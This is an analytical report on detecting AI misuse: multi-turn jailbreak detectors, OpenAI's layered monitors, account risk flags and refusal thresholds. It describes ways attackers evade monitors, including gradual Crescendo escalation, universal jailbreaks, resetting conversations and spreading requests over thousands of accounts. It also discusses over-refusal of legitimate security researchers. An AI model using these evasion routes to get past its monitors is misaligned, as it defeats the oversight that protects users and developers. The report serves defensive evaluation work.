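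The evaluation used 537 human-written attacks and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. GradSafe, scoring three user messages at a time, reached 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations written by an AI model, but 0.76 against 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. A threshold that flagged 9% of the AI-written harmless conversations flagged 91% of the WildChat ones.

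The best amount of history depended on the model and the attack:

| User messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The researchers think that on Llama, ordinary messages diluted the signal from the suspicious ones. On Qwen, scoring all the messages together worked best, though no setting was much better than guessing. The detector often scored the 149 successful Crescendo attacks, which escalate gradually, as safer than real harmless conversations. It reads only the user's messages, but the harmful content in these attacks tends to appear in the model's replies.

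The WildChat figures may be somewhat too pessimistic because the researchers found jailbreak templates among the supposedly harmless conversations and left them in. Both models are also small. Even so, anyone choosing a monitor should test it on real traffic from the product it will protect, with the model it will watch.

Some classifiers can detect attacks well when they read a conversation's messages joined into one transcript. Mishra and colleagues tested classifiers on 750 human-written attacks and 222 harmless conversations, all with three user messages. They report an AUC of 0.997 for Qwen3Guard, a small open safety model that read the full transcript, but only 0.695 for a small Llama Guard model. The attacks and harmless conversations came from different collections, so topic or style may have made them easier to separate.

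Conversation length can also reveal which conversations are attacks. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, an older test set, every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect score. The harmless conversations in a test need to be as long as the attacks.

### A detector built for long conversations

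Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler encode each message separately, then use a second network to compare the results. The second network works mainly with a short numerical summary of each message, but it can also use individual words. They trained the system on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
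|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading the latest four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Simple average of the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Full hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The comparison with the simple average is the most informative because both detectors used the same kind of encoder and training data. An average gives every message equal weight, so one harmful request in a long harmless conversation barely changes it. Without access to individual words, the detector still caught 90.8% of jailbreaks, but its false positive rate rose to 5.1%, partly because ordinary step-by-step instruction can resemble gradual escalation.

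The gap between this detector and Claude is harder to interpret. The detector's training set shared several sources with the test set, although the researchers removed duplicates, and Claude had no comparable training. More than half of the test attacks were also synthetic.

A 2.8% false positive rate would also be high for a large service. If one conversation in a thousand were a jailbreak attempt, the monitor would raise about 30 false alarms for every attack it caught.

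The detector isn't yet suited to long agent runs. It keeps only the latest 24 messages, or about 12 exchanges, and cuts each message off at 256 tokens. It would soon lose an attacker's first steps, and it would miss most of a long tool result. The main test also scored conversations once, near the end, so it doesn't show how early the detector would have stopped an attack.

### The GPT-5.6 monitor

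The monitoring system that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6 uses cheap checks to decide when to run more expensive ones:

1. Activation classifiers watch the numbers inside the model as it writes. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on its way to the user.
2. A separate check decides whether the content is actually harmful. If it is, the system blocks the reply, and otherwise the text resumes.
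3. A fast topic classifier scans messages in every conversation for biological, chemical and cybersecurity content, and passes anything relevant to a reasoning monitor.
4. The reasoning monitor, a specially trained model, decides where the reply falls in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

The activation classifiers run only on the two larger models, Sol and Terra, and only for higher-risk uses. Conversations they flag as concerning also go to the reasoning monitor. OpenAI trains the classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ, which is consistent with the poor transfer between models in the gradient study. But that study doesn't show that OpenAI's classifiers are fragile, because activations and gradients are different signals.

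OpenAI reports recall for the whole system:

| Recall | Overall | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

If "overall" counts a case as caught when either the prompt or the reply triggers the monitor, checking prompts adds less than one percentage point to the share of cybersecurity cases caught. The two checks would then miss mostly the same cases and protect much less than two independent checks would.

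The test set was deliberately difficult. It combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real use, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior that hadn't appeared in real use. Subject experts and OpenAI employees checked the examples. The monitor might catch a larger share of ordinary misuse than of these cases. But real cases get into a test set only if someone has found them, so the figures could overstate how much unnoticed misuse the monitor catches.

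OpenAI gives no false positive rate alongside the recall figures. For every million harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrongful blocks, and 5% would mean 50,000. Without the false positive rate, readers can't tell how often a block is correct, or whether a monitor with higher recall is better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones or just blocks more of both.

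The recall figures also don't show how the monitor performs against a determined attacker. An attack with ten harmful replies gives the monitor ten chances to catch it, but a universal jailbreak could get all ten replies past the monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute often developed universal cyber jailbreaks against the full system within hours. Its testers could see the reasoning monitor's chain of thought and the classifiers' labels, so an outsider would probably need longer.

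### Wider context for high-risk users of Astra

A monitor confined to one conversation is weak against an attacker who opens a new one. In the password example, an attacker who opened a new conversation after turn 4 would reset the total from 2.67 to zero and keep what the assistant had already revealed.

OpenAI says it gives its monitors more context for high-risk users and has improved how Astra's safeguards handle "cross conversation context". Together, these statements suggest that the monitors can use earlier conversations when evaluating a high-risk user's current one. OpenAI doesn't say how far back this context goes, or whether it consists of full transcripts or summaries.

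A summary may be enough for some purposes. In its tests of conversations about self-harm and violence, OpenAI also uses a safeguard called "safety context", which combines safety signals from different conversations. A cyber monitor could similarly store a short note about a suspicious request and use it when a related request arrives. That would take less compute than rereading everything, but the note might omit a detail that seems important only later.

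Limiting the wider context to high-risk users takes much less computation than using it for everyone. If all accounts were equally active, reading 20 times as much text for 1% of them would increase the monitor's total reading by 19%. However, someone who spreads an attack over several conversations gets the wider monitoring only after something else has raised suspicion.

Reading more text also takes time, which matters when the monitor has to finish before the user sees a reply or the agent acts. A two-second check before each of 300 tool calls would add ten minutes to a run. A monitor can instead run alongside the agent, as OpenAI's separate monitor for misaligned behavior does, but OpenAI acknowledges that this monitor may intervene only after a harmful action.

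Reading a user's earlier conversations also reduces their privacy, since those conversations may cover health, legal problems or an employer's secrets unrelated to the suspicious request. A wrongly flagged user loses more privacy than other users, and the extra material gives the monitor more chances to raise another false alarm. If those alarms count toward the account's risk flag, the monitoring could keep an innocent user flagged.

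OpenAI has agreed not to retain some business customers' data, so there may be no earlier conversations to read. OpenAI also says that for some API requests without a lasting conversation identifier, the misalignment monitor can check each request but can't join them into a full trajectory or pause the conversation automatically. A misuse monitor would probably have the same problem.

Requests in a long agent run often include the earlier messages, because the model needs them to continue the task. A monitor could read that history without storing it, but the customer's software supplies the history and could leave out or rewrite the suspicious parts. Storing only a running risk score would avoid keeping the text and make such editing less useful. The developer would still need a way to link requests from the same user and an agreement that lets it keep the score.

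## Deciding which users are high risk

Astra's stricter boundary and wider monitoring help only if OpenAI applies them to the right accounts. OpenAI usually knows little about an account beyond its conversations and sign-up details.

### What can raise a flag

The easiest evidence to collect is repeated blocked requests, because the monitor already produces it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI looks for repeated attempts at large-scale vulnerability research or at exploit chaining, which combines several flaws into one attack. In biology, it looks for repeated attempts to get practical help that its policy prohibits.

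A simple count of blocks is unfair to heavy users. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, and the developer flags any account with three blocks in a month. Someone who sends 600 requests a month has about a 2% chance of a false flag, while someone whose agents send 10,000 is almost certain to get one. Flagging accounts by the share of their requests that are blocked would fix this, but an attacker could then hide harmful requests among thousands of harmless ones. Giving more weight to severe blocks helps with both problems if ordinary work rarely triggers them.

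Escalation toward a harmful goal can count against a user even when each request is permissible. OpenAI says it may act against dual-use activity if it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". But students also move from basic questions to advanced ones. A better sign of misuse is a shift from understanding a flaw to using it on a system the user has no permission to test, but users can lie about permission.

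Anthropic looks for patterns of this kind by having a model summarize each interaction and then analyzing the summaries together. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that this can expose an influence campaign in which no single post breaks the rules. Anthropic also looks for unusual spikes in an account's activity. A spike alone is weak evidence, because a customer launching a new product can also cause one.

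Links to banned accounts are another source of evidence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, says the company may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. It doesn't say how OpenAI links the accounts. A shared payment card would be fairly strong evidence that two accounts belong to the same person. A shared internet address would be much weaker evidence, because a whole university may use the same one.

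Human investigators can add information from outside the service. Anthropic checks its own records against published reports of abuse and watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the classifiers that flagged the account, but investigators can do this for only a small share of accounts.

### Automated and human review

OpenAI sets separate risk thresholds for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. Only some accounts that reach a threshold go to a human reviewer, so OpenAI doesn't promise human review before it applies stricter settings to an account. The thresholds vary between products, and OpenAI doesn't publish them. Publishing them would help attackers stay just below them, but without them outsiders can't tell how much evidence OpenAI needs to flag an account.

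People have a larger role in OpenAI's process for handling violence. Trained reviewers read the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behavior over time, then decide whether to act, escalate or dismiss the case. OpenAI says this is because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent. The same is true of cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes something close to OpenAI's higher-risk tier. Anthropic may temporarily make its safety filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its policies. It acknowledges that the filters produce both false positives and false negatives, but doesn't say how many violations trigger the change.

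### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to people seriously misusing it. A detector catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 90 misusers and about 5,000 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of the flagged users are misusers.

If the developer acts only when a second, independent signal of the same quality agrees, 81 of the 90 misusers remain flagged, along with about 25 of the 5,000 innocent people. About 76% of the flagged accounts then belong to misusers. Before any signal, the odds that an account belongs to a misuser are 1 to 9,999. Each signal multiplies those odds by 180, because it is 180 times as likely to flag a misuser as an innocent person (90% divided by 0.5%). After two signals, the odds are about 3.2 to 1.

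Real signals are seldom independent because the same innocent activity can set off several of them. A security researcher may trigger a topic classifier, get requests blocked, and then look persistent by rewording them. Suppose a fifth of the 5,000 innocent people are researchers like this, and the second signal flags all of them too:

| | Misusers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
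|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Two independent signals | 81 | about 25 | 76% |
| Two signals that both flag the researchers | 81 | about 1,020 | 7% |

A third signal based on the same conversations might not help much. Evidence from a different source, such as a link to a banned account, should improve accuracy more. Human review might also add little if the reviewer sees only those conversations, although a person may recognize legitimate research that a classifier doesn't. Reviewing the 5,090 accounts that the first signal flagged would take about 1,700 hours at 20 minutes each, or most of a year for one full-time reviewer.

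The same detector works much better for common kinds of abuse. If 1% of accounts were sending spam, it would flag 9,000 spammers and about 5,000 innocent people, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be right. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector with a good record on spam will be reliable for attempts to build a biological weapon.

Published ban totals don't measure how common serious misuse is. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. The totals can include people who used Claude from an unsupported region or broke other terms of service, and one operator may run thousands of the accounts. The eightfold rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or a change in enforcement. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the later period,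 but that doesn't give the error rate, because many wrongly banned people may never appeal.

Estimating how many misusers a detector misses is harder still. In the example, the first signal misses ten misusers among almost a million unflagged accounts, so reviewers would have to check about 100,000 of those accounts at random to find one. A more practical method is to have testers run realistic misuse from accounts the monitoring team doesn't know about, and count how many of those accounts get flagged. The result applies only to the kinds of misuse the testers thought to imitate.

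### Location, age and other traits

Developers do use some traits unrelated to a user's behavior, mostly to decide who can have access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that, for national security reasons, the company doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. OpenAI is restricting its trusted access program for cybersecurity, also called Daybreak, in "high-risk jurisdictions" and for "high-risk entities", but doesn't name them. The program is also unavailable in some regions and closed to people under 18. If an applicant fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't explain the checks behind the result.

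OpenAI also applies tighter limits on subjects such as sexual content and self-harm when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. These limits are meant to protect the user and don't imply that the user is dangerous.

It is unclear whether OpenAI also uses location to flag misuse. The company says it uses "a variety of signals" to assess potential misuse from an account's behavior, which suggests that behavior matters most but doesn't rule out other evidence.

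Location would be weak evidence of misuse. If serious misuse were twice as common in one country as elsewhere, an account there might have a 2 in 10,000 chance of belonging to a misuser instead of 1 in 10,000. Flagging every account in that country would be wrong 9,998 times out of 10,000. Attackers can also disguise their location with a proxy, and honest users can't clear a location-based flag by behaving well. These are good reasons to base risk flags on behavior and to state any rules about location or age openly as conditions of access.

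### Accounts, organizations and end users

A developer wants to identify dangerous people but normally flags accounts, and a family or a small laboratory may share one account. If one colleague asks about a software flaw and another asks about the layout of the company's network, their combined history may look like preparation for an attack, and a flag would restrict them both.

OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes attackers who take over a trusted user's account. A long record of good behavior would help such an attacker, so a monitor should weigh sudden changes in behavior as well as the account's overall record.

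The problem is larger when another company builds an app on a developer's model. OpenAI may see all the app's requests as coming from one organization, even if thousands of people use it. If one in every 10,000 people misuses the model, an app with 10,000 users has a 63% chance of including at least one misuser. Cutting off the whole organization could punish up to 9,999 people for one person's behavior.

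OpenAI's solution is the safety identifier, a label that the app attaches to each request to show which end user sent it. Each user's label should stay the same, and OpenAI recommends making it by hashing a username or email address, which produces a string of characters that doesn't directly reveal the original. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, documentation for a service that passes requests to several AI companies, describes sending identifiers to Anthropic and Meta as well.

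According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, when suspicious traffic passes a threshold and the customer has not supplied identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organization from the models concerned. If the customer has supplied them, OpenAI may cut off only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain face similar limits, with additional checks on individual requests. This implies that OpenAI keeps some running record of suspicious activity for these customers, even if it doesn't keep the text.

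OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a similar process. An organization that repeatedly reaches a high risk threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model. An identifier for each end user lets OpenAI block that user instead, but the whole organization can still lose access after repeated violations.

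That remaining threat to the organization is probably necessary, because the customer controls the identifiers. A dishonest customer could invent a new identifier for every request and make one attacker look like thousands of people. Even an honest app may lose track of users who don't log in. OpenAI lets such apps send a session ID instead, but it may change the next time the person visits.

Customers can also do some of the flagging. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that they have people review prompts a model has marked as harmful, then restrict or remove users with high violation rates. A customer may know things that Anthropic doesn't, such as whether a user works for a hospital. But it also has a financial reason not to remove users who pay, so the model's developer can't rely entirely on the customer's judgment.

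### New accounts and divided work

The simplest way to escape a flag is to open another account. After a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT and that the shooter had used a second account. The company found that account only after police released the shooter's name, according to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI said it already had a system for detecting banned users who return and promised to improve it. We can't tell from one case how often the system fails.

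Anthropic found that Chinese AI companies were getting around its restrictions to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. They used commercial proxy services, which resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

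If the developer flagged accounts at their third blocked request, a network of 20,000 accounts could spread 40,000 blocked requests evenly without any being flagged. However, distillation is unusually easy to split across accounts because each question can stand alone. A cyberattack takes many connected steps, so an attacker who switched accounts would have to carry over the earlier results, though an automated agent could do much of that work.

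Developers can respond by scoring linked accounts as a group. Anthropic detected a distillation campaign by the company MiniMax while it was still under way, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic evidently followed the campaign as a whole, although the accounts were separate. But with group scoring, one wrong link can cast suspicion on everyone in the group.

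Treating all new accounts as high risk would catch some users who return under a new account, but most people who sign up are innocent. A developer could instead make accounts harder to replace. OpenAI advises its API customers to require users to log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. These checks take some privacy from honest users, and an operator with enough stolen cards could still pass them. The checks are easier to justify for the most sensitive capabilities than for ordinary use.

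### Flags that create their own evidence

If the extra refusals in a stricter tier count as evidence of misuse, a mistaken flag can become permanent.

Suppose a security researcher sends 100 legitimate but borderline requests a month. The standard boundary wrongly refuses 2% of them, and the stricter boundary for flagged users refuses 20%. The developer flags anyone with at least five refusals in a month, and uses the same rule each month to decide whether to keep the flag. If the errors are independent, the researcher has about a 5% chance of being flagged in any month, and nearly a 50% chance over a year. Once flagged, the researcher can expect 20 refusals a month and has almost no chance of getting fewer than five, even though the requests haven't changed.

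The developer can avoid this by judging every account against the standard boundary. When the stricter tier refuses a request, a classifier checks whether the standard tier would have refused it too, and the refusal counts only if it would have. The researcher would go back to an average of two countable refusals a month, and the flag would probably lapse at the next review.

Rewording a refused request can cause a similar problem, because attackers do it to get around the safeguards and honest users do it to explain a request that the model misunderstood. Counting several attempts at the same task as one event would keep a single false refusal from being counted as five pieces of evidence. It would also hide some persistent attacks, so the developer might still keep a separate record of users who change their stated purpose with each attempt.

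Wider monitoring can also keep an innocent user flagged, so reviewers should compare its results with the same monitor's results on an equal amount of activity from a random sample of ordinary users.

### How long a flag should last

If a flag outlasts a single conversation, a mistaken flag can keep restricting the user in later ones. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) collects complaints from users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that ordinary programming words such as "token" or "scan" had triggered its cyber safeguards. They said the restriction then affected unrelated sessions and that logging out didn't remove it. These reports are anecdotal and come from people with a reason to complain, so they don't show how common the problem is.

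OpenAI planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones "in most cases", according to *Cyber Safety*, its documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex. A false alarm in a request-level check affects only that request. The GPT-5.6 and Astra cards still include account-level enforcement, which makes sense because request-level checks miss tasks split across several requests.

Anthropic removes its more sensitive filters after "a period of no or few violations". Allowing a few is sensible because an honest user whose agents send 10,000 requests a month would get about ten false blocks at an error rate of one in a thousand, and would almost never have a month without any. Anthropic doesn't say how long the period is or whether a block counts as a violation if only the more sensitive filters would have made it.

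OpenAI's cybersecurity restrictions on API customers are temporary, and its documentation refers to a seven-day period. But after what it considers a high-confidence violation, OpenAI can block an end user's safety identifier completely, and it says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". A person blocked by mistake could return only under a new identifier, and OpenAI asks its customers to prevent that. Neither system card gives an expiry date for an account's placement in the higher-risk tier.

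A developer could let old evidence gradually lose weight instead of setting one expiry date. Suppose each blocked request adds one point, the points halve every 30 days, and a user is flagged at a score of 2. A user with three blocked requests in one day would fall below 2 after about 18 days. A severe violation worth 16 points would take 90 days.

As within a single conversation, slower decay catches more of the patient attackers but also flags more honest researchers. A user blocked once every 30 days would never reach 2 points with these settings, but would be flagged at the third block if points halved every 90 days. A long half-life would be reasonable for attempts to get help with a biological weapon, which may take months, and a short one for ambiguous requests about software.

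A flag should also be lifted at a lower score than the one that raises it. In the first example, the user's score is just under 2 after 18 days, so if the flag were lifted then, one more false alarm would bring it back. Waiting until the score falls below 1 would take about 48 days and leave room for one false alarm, but it would also restrict an innocent user for a month longer.

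## How far a risk flag should move the refusal threshold

In the example with 1,000,000 accounts, fewer than 2% of flagged users were misusers, but misusers were still far more common among flagged users than among everyone else. How much stricter a developer should be with flagged users depends on how accurate the flag is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Weighing a wrongful block against a missed harm

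Let *a* be the cost of blocking a harmless request and *b* the cost of allowing a harmful one. If a request has probability p of being harmful, allowing it costs p × b on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × a. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > a / b

The left side is the odds that the request is harmful. Khadka and Das (2026) derive the same rule for bank logins in *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication*. The bank should accept a login when the odds that it comes from an impostor are below the cost of a wrongful rejection divided by the cost of a wrongful acceptance.

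The odds combine what the developer knows about the user with what the request adds. The user's record gives the prior odds. Multiplying them by the request's likelihood ratio, L, which here compares harmful requests with harmless ones, gives the odds of harm, so the developer should block when

L > (a / b) / prior odds

Suppose a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, so a/b is 1/1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each account sends one request, which is harmful only if the account belongs to a misuser.

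| Users | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | L needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with no flags | 100 | 999,900 | 10 |
| Unflagged users | 10 | about 995,000 | about 100 |
| Flagged users | 90 | about 5,000 | about 0.06 |

Flags let the developer refuse most users less often. Without flags, it would block a request with an L of 50 from anyone, but with them it can allow that request from the 99.5% of users who are unflagged. Flagged users, however, are refused even some requests that look innocent. The rule blocks their requests with an L of 0.1, although such requests are ten times as common among harmless requests as among harmful ones.

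How far a flag should move the refusal threshold depends only on the flag's accuracy. This flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 180, so it divides the L needed by 180. Being unflagged multiplies the L needed by about 10, because 99.5% of innocent users are unflagged but only 10% of misusers are. The costs and the base rate determine the L needed before the flag is considered, which is 10, but not how far the flag moves it. If the flag wrongly caught 5% of innocent users instead of 0.5%, it would divide the L needed by only 18. A developer that hasn't measured its flag's false positive rate therefore can't know how strict the higher-risk tier should be.

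### The rule with a realistic monitor

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a monitor that has Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it replies. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anthropic uses it to detect misuse. Suppose a developer instead used a monitor this accurate to block requests.

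L is 78 when the monitor fires (94 for high-priority cases) and about 0.22 when it doesn't (0.061 for high-priority cases). Without flags, the threshold is 10, so the developer should block whenever the monitor fires. With flags, the threshold for unflagged users is 100, which L never reaches, so the developer should never block them. The threshold for flagged users is 0.056 before rounding, which L always exceeds, so the developer should always block them.

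Compared with a single threshold, tiers based on risk flags cut the number of harmful requests that get through from 22 to 10, and the number of harmless requests blocked from about 10,000 to about 5,000. If each wrongful block counts as 1 and each missed harm as 1,000, the weighted total of errors falls from about 32,000 to about 15,000.

But all the wrongful blocks would fall on the same 5,000 innocent people, and the stricter tier would block every request they made. A real monitor would probably give a less extreme result, because it can produce a graded score, with some values well above 100 and others well below 0.06. Also, the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which makes its own mistakes.

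### When the assumptions fail

Misusers also send harmless requests. If only one in ten of their requests were harmful, the prior odds would fall about tenfold in every group, and the L needed to block a flagged user would rise from 0.06 to about 0.56.

A missed harm is also worse for some requests than for others. A suspected attacker can do much less damage with help fixing a web page than with a working exploit. If a missed harm is only ten times as bad as a wrongful block, the developer should block a flagged user only when L is above about 5.6. The rule is so indiscriminate toward flagged users largely because it uses one value of b for every request.

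Multiplying the prior odds by L also assumes that the request is evidence independent of the flag, which is often untrue for security researchers. Suppose the monitor fires on 1% of harmless requests overall but on 20% of those from flagged users, because many flagged users are researchers. If it still catches 78% of harmful requests, a warning about a flagged user has an L of about 4, not 78. With a threshold of 5.6, that difference would decide whether the user gets an answer. Measuring the monitor's error rates separately for flagged users would correct this.

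Attackers can also exploit the more relaxed threshold for unflagged users. A misuser who replaces a flagged account with a new one would face a threshold ten times as lenient as the one they would face if the developer had no flags. Because a new account hasn't had time to be flagged, the lack of a flag is very weak evidence that its user is low risk, and its threshold should stay near 10 until it has some history. Khadka and Das recommend choosing a policy that would still work under the worst plausible change in attackers' behavior, since people who can try repeatedly may work out where a threshold is.

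Average losses can also hide rare disasters. Khadka and Das add a penalty based on the average loss in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. In the simple rule, this has much the same effect as raising b. A similar argument supports raising a for flagged users, since refusing one person a hundred times may do more total harm than refusing a hundred people once each.

Developers rarely know a or b precisely, but they can work out the ratio that their current settings imply. A developer that blocks at an L of 10, when one request in 10,000 is harmful, is treating a missed harm as 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block. Staff can then argue about whether 1,000 is reasonable, which is easier than arguing about a classifier score.

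Khadka and Das include a "challenge", such as a one-time code, as an alternative to allowing or blocking when the extra information is worth the inconvenience and loss of privacy. For a flagged user in the example, a neutral request (L = 1) has an expected loss of about 18 if allowed and 1 if blocked, in units of a. By their formula, a challenge that gives the right answer 95% of the time would have an expected loss of 0.93 from remaining errors, plus the inconvenience, so it would hardly ever be better than blocking. At 99% accuracy, the loss from errors would be only 0.19. A weak check therefore isn't much use for flagged users when missed harms are weighted this heavily.

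### A measured trade-off

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, measured how a risk threshold trades off preventing attacks against allowing legitimate requests. In their design, an agent can only propose an action, and a separate system decides whether to run it. The system applies fixed rules, such as which tools each role may use, and denies any request whose risk score is above the threshold. The score runs from 0 to 100, with 35% coming from the prompt, 25% from the user, 20% from the sensitivity of the data, and 20% from a lack of trust in the request.

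The test used 2,000 synthetic requests, including 1,093 attacks and 555 requests that the system should have permitted. A higher threshold is more lenient.

| Risk threshold | Attacks prevented | Permitted requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |

Most of the protection came from the fixed rules. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 75 stopped only ten more attacks and denied six more permitted requests. At 25, the system stopped nearly every attack because it denied almost every request.

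Lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 stopped 92 more attacks and denied 77 more permitted requests. Ali and colleagues conclude that an operator should choose the lower threshold if a successful attack is more than about 0.84 times as bad as a wrongful denial. That figure holds only for their test set, which has about two attacks for every permitted request. In the example with one harmful request in 10,000, the same change would deny about 16,500 harmless requests for each extra attack it stopped. Among flagged users alone, it would deny about 92 harmless requests for each extra attack stopped. If a successful attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful denial, the lower threshold is worthwhile for flagged users but not for everyone.

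Removing the user's risk from the score, and giving its weight to the other parts, barely changed the results. Without it, the system prevented 74.2% of attacks instead of 74.6%, and denied the same share of permitted requests. The test doesn't measure how useful a real flag would be, because Ali and colleagues assigned each user's risk at random.

The formula shows how a score can create a tier of users without anyone explicitly defining one. Raising a user's risk from 0 to 100 adds 25 points to the score of every request, which has the same effect as lowering that user's threshold from 75 to 50. The researchers chose the weights as a matter of policy rather than deriving them from probabilities. A developer using a score like this should check whether the risk flag is accurate enough to justify those 25 points.

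### The older example of risk-based login

Websites have used a similar method for years to decide when a password isn't enough. Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, studied a model comparable to ones that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn have used. For each login feature, such as the IP address or browser, the model divides how common the value is among all logins by how common it is in that user's history. It multiplies these ratios together, along with one that reflects how likely the user's account is to be attacked, to get a risk score. If the score is too high, the site asks for more proof, such as confirmation by email.

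The researchers replayed 9,555 logins by 780 users of a website for medical students, and simulated attackers who knew the password and imitated the victim's location and browser. Blocking just under 98% of these attacks required no extra checks for the typical user. Blocking 99.5% required a check about every sixth login, and blocking 99.92% required one every two or three logins.

Small changes in the threshold could also have large effects. In a simpler model that counted how many features matched the user's history, a tiny change cut the share of attacks blocked from 98.3% to 74.7%. Such a score can take only a few values, so strictness changes in jumps. A developer with three or four risk tiers could have the same problem, so it should test the settings on either side of the one it plans to use.

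Risk-based login is only partly comparable to flagging users for AI misuse. An extra login check protects the account holder as a potential victim, whereas a misuse flag treats them as a potential attacker. An honest user can usually pass a login check in a minute or so, but a refusal may end their task. These differences are reasons to accept fewer false alarms from a misuse flag than from a login check.

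### Anthropic's safety margin

A developer can also be stricter with everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of requests that Anthropic's classifiers block even though the company considers them probably benign. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. This lowered the L that the rule requires to block a request, for every user of that model.

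Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, are normal work for security professionals but could do serious harm. The classifiers should block these too.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, lean toward defense. The classifiers still block a large fraction of them, and these blocks make up much of the safety margin.
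- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing security updates, should get through. Any blocks are probably false positives.

The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks. If a technique gets only slightly past the classifier, it reaches requests that were probably harmless. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same, and regards the technique as a jailbreak that reached only into the margin.

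The US government still imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 after learning of the Amazon report, and Anthropic suspended both for all users for more than two weeks. A developer's estimate of b may therefore have to include the government's reaction as well as the harm an attacker could do. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

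Unlike risk tiers, a safety margin works on the first request from a new account, and it doesn't require the developer to store anyone's history or work out which accounts belong together. Its main disadvantage is that the model refuses millions of innocent users more often.

Improving the classifier can reduce unnecessary blocks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it cut these fallbacks by about 85% in August. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology.

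Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which benefits every user and doesn't require the company to judge individual users. A developer should probably try improving its classifiers before adding a stricter tier. However, a count of blocks can't confirm Anthropic's claim, because it doesn't show how many harmful requests got through.

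### Judging the request or the user

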